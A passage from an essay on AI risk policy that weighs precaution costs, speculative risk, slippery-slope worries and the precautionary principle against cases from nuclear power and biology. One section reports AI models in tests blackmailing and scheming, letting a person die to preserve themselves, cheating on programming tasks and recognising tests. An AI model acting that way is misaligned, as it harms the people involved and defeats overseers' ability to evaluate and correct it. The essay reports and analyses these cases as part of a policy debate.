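The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows what can happen when managers reverse that burden. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, warned the day before the launch that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the explosion killed all seven crew members. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission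 of inquiry, found that the engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price thinks AI should meet a much higher standard than either. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

The idea behind the rule is to compare a precaution's cost with its expected benefit. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* that otherwise has a probability *p* of happening, its expected benefit is *p* × *L*, so it is worth its cost if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. A testing programme that costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, is worth paying for if the chance of the loss is above one in 10,000. If the programme had only a one in ten chance of working, the threshold would rise to one in 1,000.

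The table applies the formula to three precautions against the same $100 trillion loss. The costs are made up for illustration.

| Precaution | Cost | Threshold if it always works | Threshold if it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting | $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| A one-year pause | $1 trillion | 1% | 10% |
| A long ban | $20 trillion | 20% | Never worth the cost |

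At the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, testing would be worth its cost in both columns, a pause would be worth it only if it worked reliably, and a ban would not be worth it in either column. But extinction would be far worse than losing a year's output. A loss ten times larger would cut every threshold to a tenth, and an infinite loss would cut them all to zero.

Price's figure of one in ten million is a much better threshold for investigating a danger than for banning a technology. Hardly any inventor could show that the risk from a new technology was that small, so a ban at this threshold would revive the generality objection. The chance of a mistake in the estimate itself is also much higher than one in ten million. But if the threshold only decides which dangers people investigate, it could have applied to every technology in history without preventing any of them.

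Price's rule seems to contradict a common reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls their prediction an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. But believing that a disaster will happen requires much more evidence than taking a precaution against it. A doctor, for example, can order a heart test for a patient who is probably healthy. It is fair to demand extraordinary evidence from Yudkowsky and Soares because they are nearly certain of extinction and want a worldwide ban, but much less fair to demand it from someone who puts the risk at 5% and wants more testing.

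The *Nature* editorial also claimed that talk of doomsday distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) tests this argument step by step, including the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Investment in generative AI rose about eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They add that extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. If talk of extinction does distract people, that harm could be included in *C*.

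### Speculative risk and normal technology

The formula is useful only if people have some idea of *p*, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they do. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes their argument about probability at length. Forecasters can base an estimate on similar past events, as car insurers do, or on a precise model, as poker players do. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is available for AI catastrophe, which leaves only personal judgment, and people's estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

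"AI as Normal Technology" calls a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. The paper treats nuclear war differently because most of the uncertainty is about decisions that people have not made yet. It classes catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid, since that risk depends on assumptions about AI systems that researchers can investigate. It recommends that governments make reducing this uncertainty a major goal and build resilience that will help whatever happens.

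AI Futures Project rejects this distinction, replying that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. A quarter of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and a quarter put it above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the whole future would give nuclear war and AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0% or 100%, but everyone else has to use judgment. The reply only partly succeeds, because everyone agrees that nuclear war is possible, given that the weapons exist, while people still dispute whether AI could take control at all.

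The group also objects that ignoring speculative risks would be dangerous even if the category made sense. It cites Cowen's March 2020 article on two ways of thinking about the coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread of cases, while "base-raters" expected the world to stay roughly as it was because it usually does. Cowen was unsure which camp was wiser, but he admitted his own concerns were rising. AI Futures Project thinks the growthers were right to act on their best guess before they could be certain.

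Narayanan and Kapoor do not explicitly tell governments to ignore speculative risks, and their asteroid example is a good argument against doing so. Astronomers could rule out a collision only because they had taken the 2% chance seriously enough to keep watching. However, they could watch YR4 cheaply and had years to spare. With AI, the observation that settles the question might be the behaviour of a system already powerful enough to take over.

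The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* focuses on the burden of strong measures and argues that the more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger its justification should be. One sign of an extraordinary measure is that it bypasses normal government, for example through emergency declarations. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military conflict. If controlling AI would be as burdensome, *C* is much larger than supporters of a ban may assume, and a ban requires a correspondingly higher *p*.

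Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give more attention to AI's abilities in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and note that some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, such as opponents of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

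Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but they see a growing gap between these and long, open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that AI would begin to improve itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years. Kapoor and colleagues will lose one reason to doubt that forecast if reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, and the forecast will have been wrong if the papers are still poor in 2035.

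### Whether the case for concern can be tested

Some critics think the case for concern makes no testable predictions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written for their company Mechanize, accept that it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to point to an existing hostile superintelligence, but they ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems. They argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies trained these systems to sound friendly, so their friendliness is little evidence of the systems' goals. Barnett and colleagues object that anyone's friendliness could be dismissed in this way. A colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but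 nobody should believe it without some specific reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence of misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, blackmailed and schemed in tests. In a scenario invented by Anthropic, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Another Claude model regularly cheated on programming tasks. The chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and chatbots have drawn some people into delusions and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares think such behaviour is to be expected from systems with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that it is rare and humanlike, since people also cheat, flatter and blackmail.

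The claim that models have "human drives" is no easier to refute than the claim that they have "alien drives", because people have done almost everything that a chatbot could do in words. It is also only partly reassuring, because some people do terrible things when they gain power. Barnett and colleagues have a better argument, based on the record of improvement. Over successive versions, developers found and corrected faults in their language models, which became far more controllable. Barnett and colleagues expect future systems to pass through many intermediate levels of power, like that of Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which cannot take over the world. Developers could then keep correcting mistakes along the way.

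If a model's bad behaviour in tests is evidence that it is dangerous, its good behaviour must be some evidence that it is safe. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 20% of tests and a safe one in 10%, and that a tester initially sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. One case of misbehaviour should raise that estimate to 18%, while one clean test should lower it to 9%. A clean test is weaker evidence than a failure, but ten independent clean tests would lower the estimate to about 3%. They would count for much less if the model could tell that it was being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore give good behaviour little weight, but they can't dismiss it entirely while counting the blackmail as evidence of danger.

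A review in Lawfare argues more moderately that their central claim is unproven because the risk of extinction depends on three open questions. An unproven claim can still be tested. Developers can measure whether more capable models deceive people more often and whether training removes the deception or only hides it. But testing a weak model cannot settle whether a much stronger one would behave the same way.

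### What AI systems had done by late 2026

AI had already done harm by the end of 2026, though nothing close to a global catastrophe. People had used it for scams and fake intimate images, and chatbots had worsened some users' mental illness. Evidence about loss of control was much less complete. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that in February experts still disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

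The tests that Yudkowsky and Soares cite are evidence for the case for concern, because models that blackmail and cheat do not reliably behave as their makers intended. The tests do not show that any model had a lasting goal of its own or could have prevented anyone from correcting it. Of Carlsmith's six premises, they give some support to the one that well-behaved AI is hard to build, but little to the one that misbehaviour would grow until humanity lost all control. The test conditions were also artificial, and a model might act differently outside a scenario that its developer had invented.

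If developers correct such faults, as Barnett and colleagues expect, later models should do better in the same tests. Because models can recognise some tests, the improvement would be much more encouraging if it also appeared in ordinary use.

### Acting while evidence is incomplete

Governments have to make decisions about AI before researchers can settle such questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this evidence dilemma, which is hard to avoid because AI abilities improve quickly while evidence about their dangers emerges slowly.

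*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, proposed in 2024 a high standard of evidence for any risk used to justify a highly committal policy. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until people understood what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computers. Casper and colleagues answer that a high standard can prevent people from collecting the evidence it requires. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure, and many receive money from the companies that regulation would affect.

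Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". That is too strong, because people who ask for proof are sometimes right to doubt the danger. The article did not disclose that five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies. This is a reason to read the article carefully, but it does not answer the argument.

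Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers work, as a rule on nutrition labels does for food companies. Ignorance about the risks can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to introduce process regulation, which helps people learn about them. Casper and colleagues list 15 such process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

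Bommasani's side also wants governments to help produce evidence. By July 2025 he and many of the same researchers were recommending testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outsiders who look for faults. The two groups disagree less about these measures than about how much evidence a government needs before going beyond them.

Better evidence can be worth a great deal even if it usually wouldn't change the decision. Suppose a pause would cost $10 trillion and would reliably prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the pause saves an expected $5 trillion, which is less than it costs. But suppose research could reveal whether the true risk is 1% or 25%, with a one in six chance that it is 25%. If the risk turned out to be 1%, the government would carry on as before. If it turned out to be 25%, the government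 would pause, saving an expected $25 trillion at a cost of $10 trillion. The research is therefore worth up to a sixth of the $15 trillion difference, or $2.5 trillion. It is worth nothing if the answer comes too late or the government ignores it, so Bommasani and his colleagues favour agreeing in advance which findings would lead to which response.

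## Whether restricting AI would lead to restricting other technologies

People can accept that AI is uniquely dangerous and still oppose limits on it, because they fear what governments would limit next. This is the causal form of the generality objection, and Hanson relies on it when he predicts that a world that stops AI will go on to stop other changes. Evidence about AI can't refute it, because a government might be right about the danger and a pause might still do more harm than good if it led to needless limits on medicine or energy.

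If restricting AI makes limits on other technologies more likely, the harm depends on how much more likely. Suppose restricting AI would bring a net benefit of $1 trillion, apart from its effect on other technologies, and a general turn against new technology would cost $50 trillion. The restriction is worth having unless it raises the chance of that turn by more than two percentage points. Critics therefore need some reason to expect an increase of that size, but they don't have to show that one restriction inevitably leads to others.

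### How one law can lead to another

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh counts as a slippery slope any case where a decision that someone might favour materially raises the probability that others will later do something that person opposes, even if a clear line separates the two steps. Defenders of AI limits can say that AI differs from every other technology, but on Volokh's definition it also matters whether voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line in the same place. He describes several routes from one step to the next, and each would leave different evidence.

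Restricting AI could lead to restrictions on other technologies by setting a precedent. Rizzo and Whitman observe in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that legal decisions usually need a justification, so a slippery slope in law is a series of justifications, each leading to the next. Volokh's example is a Vermont court that relied partly on the state's earlier adoption and discrimination laws when it ordered the state to give same-sex couples the benefits of marriage. People elsewhere had dismissed as nonsense the idea that a hate-crime law could lead to gay marriage. A law that restricts AI because it might escape human control would give a judge little basis for restricting gene therapy. If the stated reason were that nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects, it would apply to almost any invention. Evidence of such a precedent would be judges or legislators citing an AI law as a reason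 to restrict something else.

Creating a new agency can also lead to wider restrictions, because its staff and the people who benefit from its work have reasons to want it to grow. A restriction can also shrink the group that would resist the next one. Volokh imagines a country where half the voters own guns, and where 20% of owners and 75% of everyone else support banning handguns. The ban gets 47.5% of the vote and fails. If costly safety training then reduces gun owners to 40% of voters, the ban gets 53%, even though nobody has changed their mind. An AI law could weaken the AI industry in the same way and make stricter AI laws easier to pass. But drug makers and solar companies could still defend their own products. To show that AI restrictions spread to other technologies this way, critics would need to find an AI agency that had sought and won powers over other fields.

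Laws can also change attitudes. Someone who knows little about the drug peyote may reasonably infer from Congress's ban that it is dangerous. Volokh expects this effect to be stronger when a subject is complicated, few people have firm views on it and most trust the lawmakers. A ban on superintelligence might persuade people to distrust powerful new technologies in general. Showing this would require polls in which support for, say, gene editing fell after the ban, and fell more than in similar countries without one.

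Political momentum depends on how strong a movement looks to legislators. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, supporters took it as proof that the gun lobby could lose, and they pressed for more. A victory over AI companies would threaten other technologies only if the winners wanted to restrict those too. Yudkowsky, Soares and Alexander want more nuclear power, but they may need allies who dislike technology more generally. Evidence that momentum was spreading would be the same organisations and donors moving on to campaigns against other inventions.

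Of the ways one restriction can lead to another, the one that best fits the strongest AI proposals is that the first makes the second easier to carry out. With a gun register, police know whose homes to search, which makes confiscation easier. A register of advanced chips would likewise help a government that later wanted to control other heavy computing. Evasion of the rules would also create pressure for tougher enforcement, and Barnett thinks an indefinite pause on AI would probably need a worldwide police state in the long run. Computing is therefore at greater risk of being restricted in this way than medicine or housing.

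A series of restrictions can look like a slippery slope even if the earlier ones didn't cause the later ones. Volokh recounts in *Slippery Slope Arguments* that in 1993 a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, defended a measure on children's access to cigarette machines by denying that it would lead to a ban on smoking in public places. The same commission later passed such a ban. But governments in much of the world have banned smoking in public places, whether or not they had first restricted cigarette machines, so the first measure may have contributed little. A modest law can even prevent a drastic one if voters would otherwise become angry enough about inaction to demand a ban.

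### One dial for everything

Mowshowitz's 2023 essay on the dial of progress describes a more general way restrictions could spread from AI to other technologies. He wanted to explain why Cowen and Andreessen, whom he respects, had answered warnings about extinction with arguments he found bizarrely poor. His theory is that they think public debate can't handle exceptions. In effect, society has a single dial that sets how many restrictions people face in everything from AI to housing, and any warning about AI turns it toward more restriction. On this view, the best policy would be to support progress in general and make a narrow exception for the risk of extinction. But if the public can't handle the exception, people who value progress should support all of it and leave the exception to specialists working quietly.

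Cowen had said something similar about Covid. In March 2020 Hanson suggested allowing small groups to infect themselves deliberately and then isolate. Cowen compared this to the weak lockdown in the Netherlands, and Hanson protested that he had never proposed letting the virus spread freely. Cowen replied that governments could send only "a very blunt set of messages". Mowshowitz thinks much of the argument over Covid was that blunt, with one side always wanting more restrictions and the other always wanting fewer. But the public came to worry less about surfaces and outdoor meetings and more about singing indoors. He credits people who kept arguing about particular measures.

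Mowshowitz agrees that something like the dial exists. He would turn it up despite his fear of AI, partly because he thinks people in a more prosperous and hopeful society would make better decisions about AI, and would also feel less pressure to rush its development if everything else advanced faster.

He therefore proposed a bargain. People who fear AI would campaign for progress in housing, energy and medicine, and would direct their warnings at companies and officials more than at the public. They might ask companies to spend as much on safety as on new abilities, rather than to slow down. In return, people who fear stagnation would privately support well-aimed safety measures, campaign more on other subjects and decline to discuss extinction in public if they had no serious answer to it. Volokh recommends a similar remedy for political momentum, which is to combine a new restriction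 with the relaxation of an old one so that neither side looks like the winner. One law could, for example, require licenses for the largest AI systems and simplify the approval of nuclear reactors.

Several readers of the essay objected. One thought that the dial exists only insofar as influential people assume it does. Officials, for example, told the public that masks didn't work, when they could have explained that hospitals needed the limited supply first. Another thought that cheering for AI made no sense if superintelligence was only a decade or so away, since even a short delay might help. A third called the theory manipulative because it offers people only two choices and makes one of them horrible. Another worry was practical: a mass movement against AI may arise anyway, and will be cruder if specialists stay out of it. This is a serious problem for the bargain, because the specialists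 can't promise that everyone else will keep quiet.

Repeated warnings may also make people less willing to restrict technology. In February 2023, when Microsoft's new chatbot was insulting its users, Aaronson worried in *Should GPT exist?* that the public would very quickly start dismissing AI safety if experts called every rude reply a dangerous failure.

### Restraint in four fields

The history of other technologies gives some idea of how far restrictions spread. Critics of limits on AI usually cite nuclear power, where restriction did harm, and supporters can cite biology, where some limits stayed narrow.

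| Field | What people stopped or limited | How long | Where similar limits appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident | Germany closed about half its capacity; Japan stopped all its reactors | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023; Japan began lasting restarts in 2015 | Other countries' reactors |
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments, then all of them to varying degrees | A pause from July 1974 to February 1975, then rules that were mostly gone by about 1982 | Human gene therapy; modified crops in Europe |
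| Human reproductive cloning | Using cloned embryos to start a pregnancy | Since the late 1990s | Cloned embryos for research, in some countries |
| Mirror life | Creating mirror bacteria | Since December 2024, voluntarily | None yet, though scientists are debating earlier steps |

In each field, similar limits appeared mainly on the same technique or a close relative of it. This is good evidence that restrictions can grow, but much weaker evidence that restricting one technology endangers all the others.

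### The cost of giving up nuclear power

In the same essay, Aaronson argues that anti-nuclear campaigners worsened climate change. He accuses them of assuming that a reactor cheap enough to compete can't yet be safe enough, a rule that sets no limit on how much safety to require. He admits that his verdict on the campaigners could change, for example if global warming turned out to be preventing an ice age. One reader added that many campaigners in the 1970s expected oil to run out soon, so they could hardly have foreseen decades of extra fossil fuel use. Nuclear power declined partly because building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected. France had protesters too, but built more than 50 reactors.

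Economists have measured the cost of Germany's retreat from nuclear power more precisely. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant records to train a model that predicts each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then compared what happened up to 2019 with a simulation in which Germany kept its reactors (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even after allowing for the faster growth of renewables. The closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution killed more people.

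Other estimates are higher. An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), put the cost at about $12 billion a year, and Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes its estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 24,000 deaths in total, or about 1,600 a year since 2011. Germans are still arguing about the decision. Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) reports that the head of the International Energy Agency called the phase-out a "historic mistake".

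The closures also made a serious accident at those reactors much less likely. Suppose such an accident would cost €400 billion. Closing the reactors, at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, would then be worthwhile only if they would otherwise have had an accident at least every 50 to 130 years. Germany shut eight reactors in 2011, so that equals one accident for every 400 to 1,070 years of reactor operation. By then the world had seen two accidents with very large releases of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one for every 7,000 years of reactor operation. This comparison leaves out the cost of storing waste, but it is consistent with the conclusion of Jarvis and colleagues that the decision made sense only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger.

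In Japan, the extra deaths came from cold homes. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) studied 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Power companies replaced nuclear energy with imported fossil fuels, and regulators let them raise prices at different times and by different amounts. Prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only 15% in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. Neidell and colleagues found that households used less electricity after a price rise, especially in winter, and very cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. They attribute at least 1,280 deaths in these cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be more than 4,500 if the rest of the country responded similarly.

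Neidell and colleagues compare this with a projected 130 deaths from the accident's radiation, and in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* they add an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation. The fairer comparison is with the accidents the shutdown might have prevented, because stopping the other reactors couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened. To save 4,500 lives, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in less than four years.

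These studies show that a restriction can kill more people than the danger it addresses, but not that it spreads to other technologies. Other countries, including Belgium and Switzerland, also planned to give up nuclear power, but those plans did not restrict any other technology. The best evidence of wider spread is the German Green party, which grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s and later opposed genetically modified crops. Volokh's account of momentum would lead people to expect such an organisation. However, the Greens also did a great deal to promote wind and solar power, so they did not oppose technology in general.

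*The Enemies of Progress*, published in From the New World, claims that regulation stalled nuclear power, drug discovery and high-speed transport in much the same way. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, sees the same pattern in the ethics boards that delay medical research and the reviews that delay new housing. But similar failures can have separate causes, and at least two US decisions on drugs and transport did not depend on the campaign against nuclear reactors. The United States tightened its drug laws in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, and it banned supersonic passenger flights over land in 1973 because of the noise.

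A law that applies to every technology is more dangerous in this respect. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, and opponents have used this requirement to delay reactors, railways, wind farms and power lines. The law covered all of these from the start, so nobody had to extend it from one technology to the next. A general duty to prove that new technology is safe would do the same on a larger scale, whereas a limit on one kind of AI system would not.

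### Limits that stayed narrow

In the early 1970s some biologists feared that recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, could give a common gut bacterium the ability to cause cancer or resist antibiotics. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues called for a voluntary pause, which scientists everywhere observed. According to Katja Grace, who has studied the episode, the pause covered only some of the research. About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under strict rules.

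The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research, issued those rules in 1976. The rules matched the precautions to the danger. Ordinary experiments needed only standard laboratory practice, while the most dangerous ones needed airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. For some work, scientists had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

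Some people tried to go further. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that on the day the rules came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated banning all such research at Harvard and MIT. The council eventually allowed it under the federal rules with some additions, and Congress considered several bills but passed none. As experiments turned out to be safe, the NIH relaxed its rules. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's oversight committee, estimates in his foreword to former NIH director Donald Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most.

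The committee behaved partly as Volokh would predict. By 1980 some of the scientists who had asked for it wanted to abolish it, but it survived and began to review human gene therapy a few years later. When another NIH director tried to abolish it in 1996, the country's largest society of microbiologists was among those who objected. In Europe the technique itself remained suspect, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The United States later placed other controls on biology, including rules on dangerous germs and a pause in funding for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, *Self-Regulation of Science*, 2016). But these controls responded to newer fears, and computing and chemistry went on as before.

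Human cloning became a serious possibility in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Many countries banned reproductive cloning, and nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. Britain banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman's womb but let scientists clone embryos for research under licence. Canada and France banned both, and the US House of Representatives twice voted to do so, though the Senate never agreed. The bans were broadest where people already objected to research on embryos. Meanwhile, breeders continued to clone cattle, horses and pets.

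The newest example is mirror life. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the work. They wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue, since some could become long-lasting drugs. Scientists have since debated whether the research should stop earlier, for example before anyone builds a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. The case doesn't prove much, because it is recent, nobody was close to creating such bacteria, and no company was selling them.

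Restraint stayed narrow when scientists could name what they wanted to stop and people could still get most of the benefits in other ways. British doctors, for example, could study cloned embryos without producing cloned babies. It also helped that the restricted group was small and largely agreed with the limits, and that the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Finally, regulators could watch thousands of experiments and relax the rules when the feared accidents did not happen.

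Limits on AI could have some of these features. A law could restrict only the most capable general systems and leave people free to use AI for medical scans and translation. But AI companies are rich and disagree about the danger, and no single funder can restrain them all. It would also be harder to know when to relax a ban on superintelligence, because experience with weaker systems may not show that a much stronger one is safe. Such a ban could last a long time without spreading to other technologies.

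### Whether opposition to AI is spreading

Some restrictions on AI have stayed limited to a single use. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) reports that more than 20 American cities and states had banned or restricted police use of facial recognition, and that some had since reversed their decisions. Voters and officials could evidently distinguish this use of AI from others, and change their minds about it. The article favours refusing to build some harmful systems at all, but tells readers to worry less about robot superintelligence. People who want to restrict AI for such different reasons may not stay allied long enough to oppose other technologies.

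Polls also count against the idea that people become more or less hostile to all technologies together. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. The share who wanted more nuclear plants also rose, from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, though it should have fallen if fear of AI made people more hostile to technology in general. These polls can't show what would happen after a strict AI law, since the United States did not have one. Support for nuclear power might also have risen even faster without the fear of AI.

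Local opposition to data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, is harder to interpret. Someone who objects to one because of electricity bills, noise or water use may not object to AI, but might object to a factory for the same reasons. If local governments respond by regulating all large users of electricity, the rules will also affect factories. A rule that applies only to data centres would be less likely to spread to other technologies, although it would also restrict computing unrelated to superintelligence.

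## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before scientists have established it. Critics often take the principle to demand that every inventor prove an invention safe, which would restrict far more than AI. Some versions do demand this, but the rules vary widely in strictness. Some would have kept people from using fire, while others would hardly have restricted its use.

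### From German pollution law to Brussels

The principle comes from West Germany, where officials in the 1970s called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "the principle of foresight". Forests and seas were deteriorating, and lawmakers restricted some pollutants they suspected of causing the damage, although the evidence was inconclusive.

The idea soon spread to other countries around the North Sea. In 1987 their ministers declared that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". In 1990 they went further, promising to act against substances that are toxic, last a long time and tend to build up in living things "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) reprints both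 declarations.

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states must apply a precautionary approach widely, according to their capabilities. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one excuse and requires very little else. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) points out that people who take no precautions still comply as long as they don't blame scientific uncertainty. They could say, for example, that the precautions cost too much.

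In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, campaigners and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding version of the principle. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. The activity's proponent, not the public, bears the burden of proof. The decision process must be open and democratic, include the people who may be affected, and consider every alternative, including no action. The participants also wanted precaution in "all human endeavors", which would include every technology.

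Small changes in wording can make a large difference. *We support the precautionary principle* (2001), by the American environmental group Sierra Club, keeps most of Rio's sentence but drops the word "cost-effective". It also requires proponents of an activity to prove that it is harmless.

The European Commission wanted guidelines that governments could apply in practice and could not use as an excuse to keep out foreign goods. In its version, officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and have scientists evaluate it as fully as possible. The principle applies only if the risk is still too uncertain to determine. Any measure should then meet several conditions:

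- *Proportionality.* The measure should match the level of protection that society has chosen, and should not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but it can also be excessive.
- *Consistency.* The measure should be comparable to those already in force in similar fields where scientists have all the data.
- *Examination of costs and benefits.* Officials should compare acting with not acting, in both the short and the long term. Public health counts for more than economic considerations.
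- *Review.* Research should continue, and officials should change or abolish the measure if new findings justify it.

A precautionary measure can be as mild as paying for research or warning the public, or as severe as the European Commission's 1996 ban on exports of British beef because of mad cow disease. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban two years later, holding that the authorities did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent. The European Union began to relax the ban in 1999 and lifted it in 2006.

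### The parts that every version shares

The philosopher Neil Manson found that all these rules share a structure, which Turner and Hartzell summarise. Each rule has a *harm condition*, which specifies the kind of damage it covers, and a *knowledge condition*, which specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage. If both conditions hold, the rule prescribes a *remedy*. The table lists these parts for Rio, Wingspread and a ban on superintelligence.

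| Rule | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causes and effects are unproven | Take precautions, and make the proponent bear the burden of proof |
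| Ban on superintelligence | Human extinction | Varies from "nobody can guarantee safety" to near-certainty | Prohibit development worldwide |

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* clearly specifies the harm as extinction and the remedy as a government prohibition on superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), calls on governments to act now, without waiting for "another warning shot".

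People can support the same ban with very different knowledge conditions. MIRI's researchers expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Someone that confident could justify starting a ban with an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, without a precautionary principle, provided the ban would work. MIRI relies on precaution mainly to decide when to end the ban, which it would keep in place until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. A supporter who puts the risk at 1% also relies on precaution to justify starting the ban.

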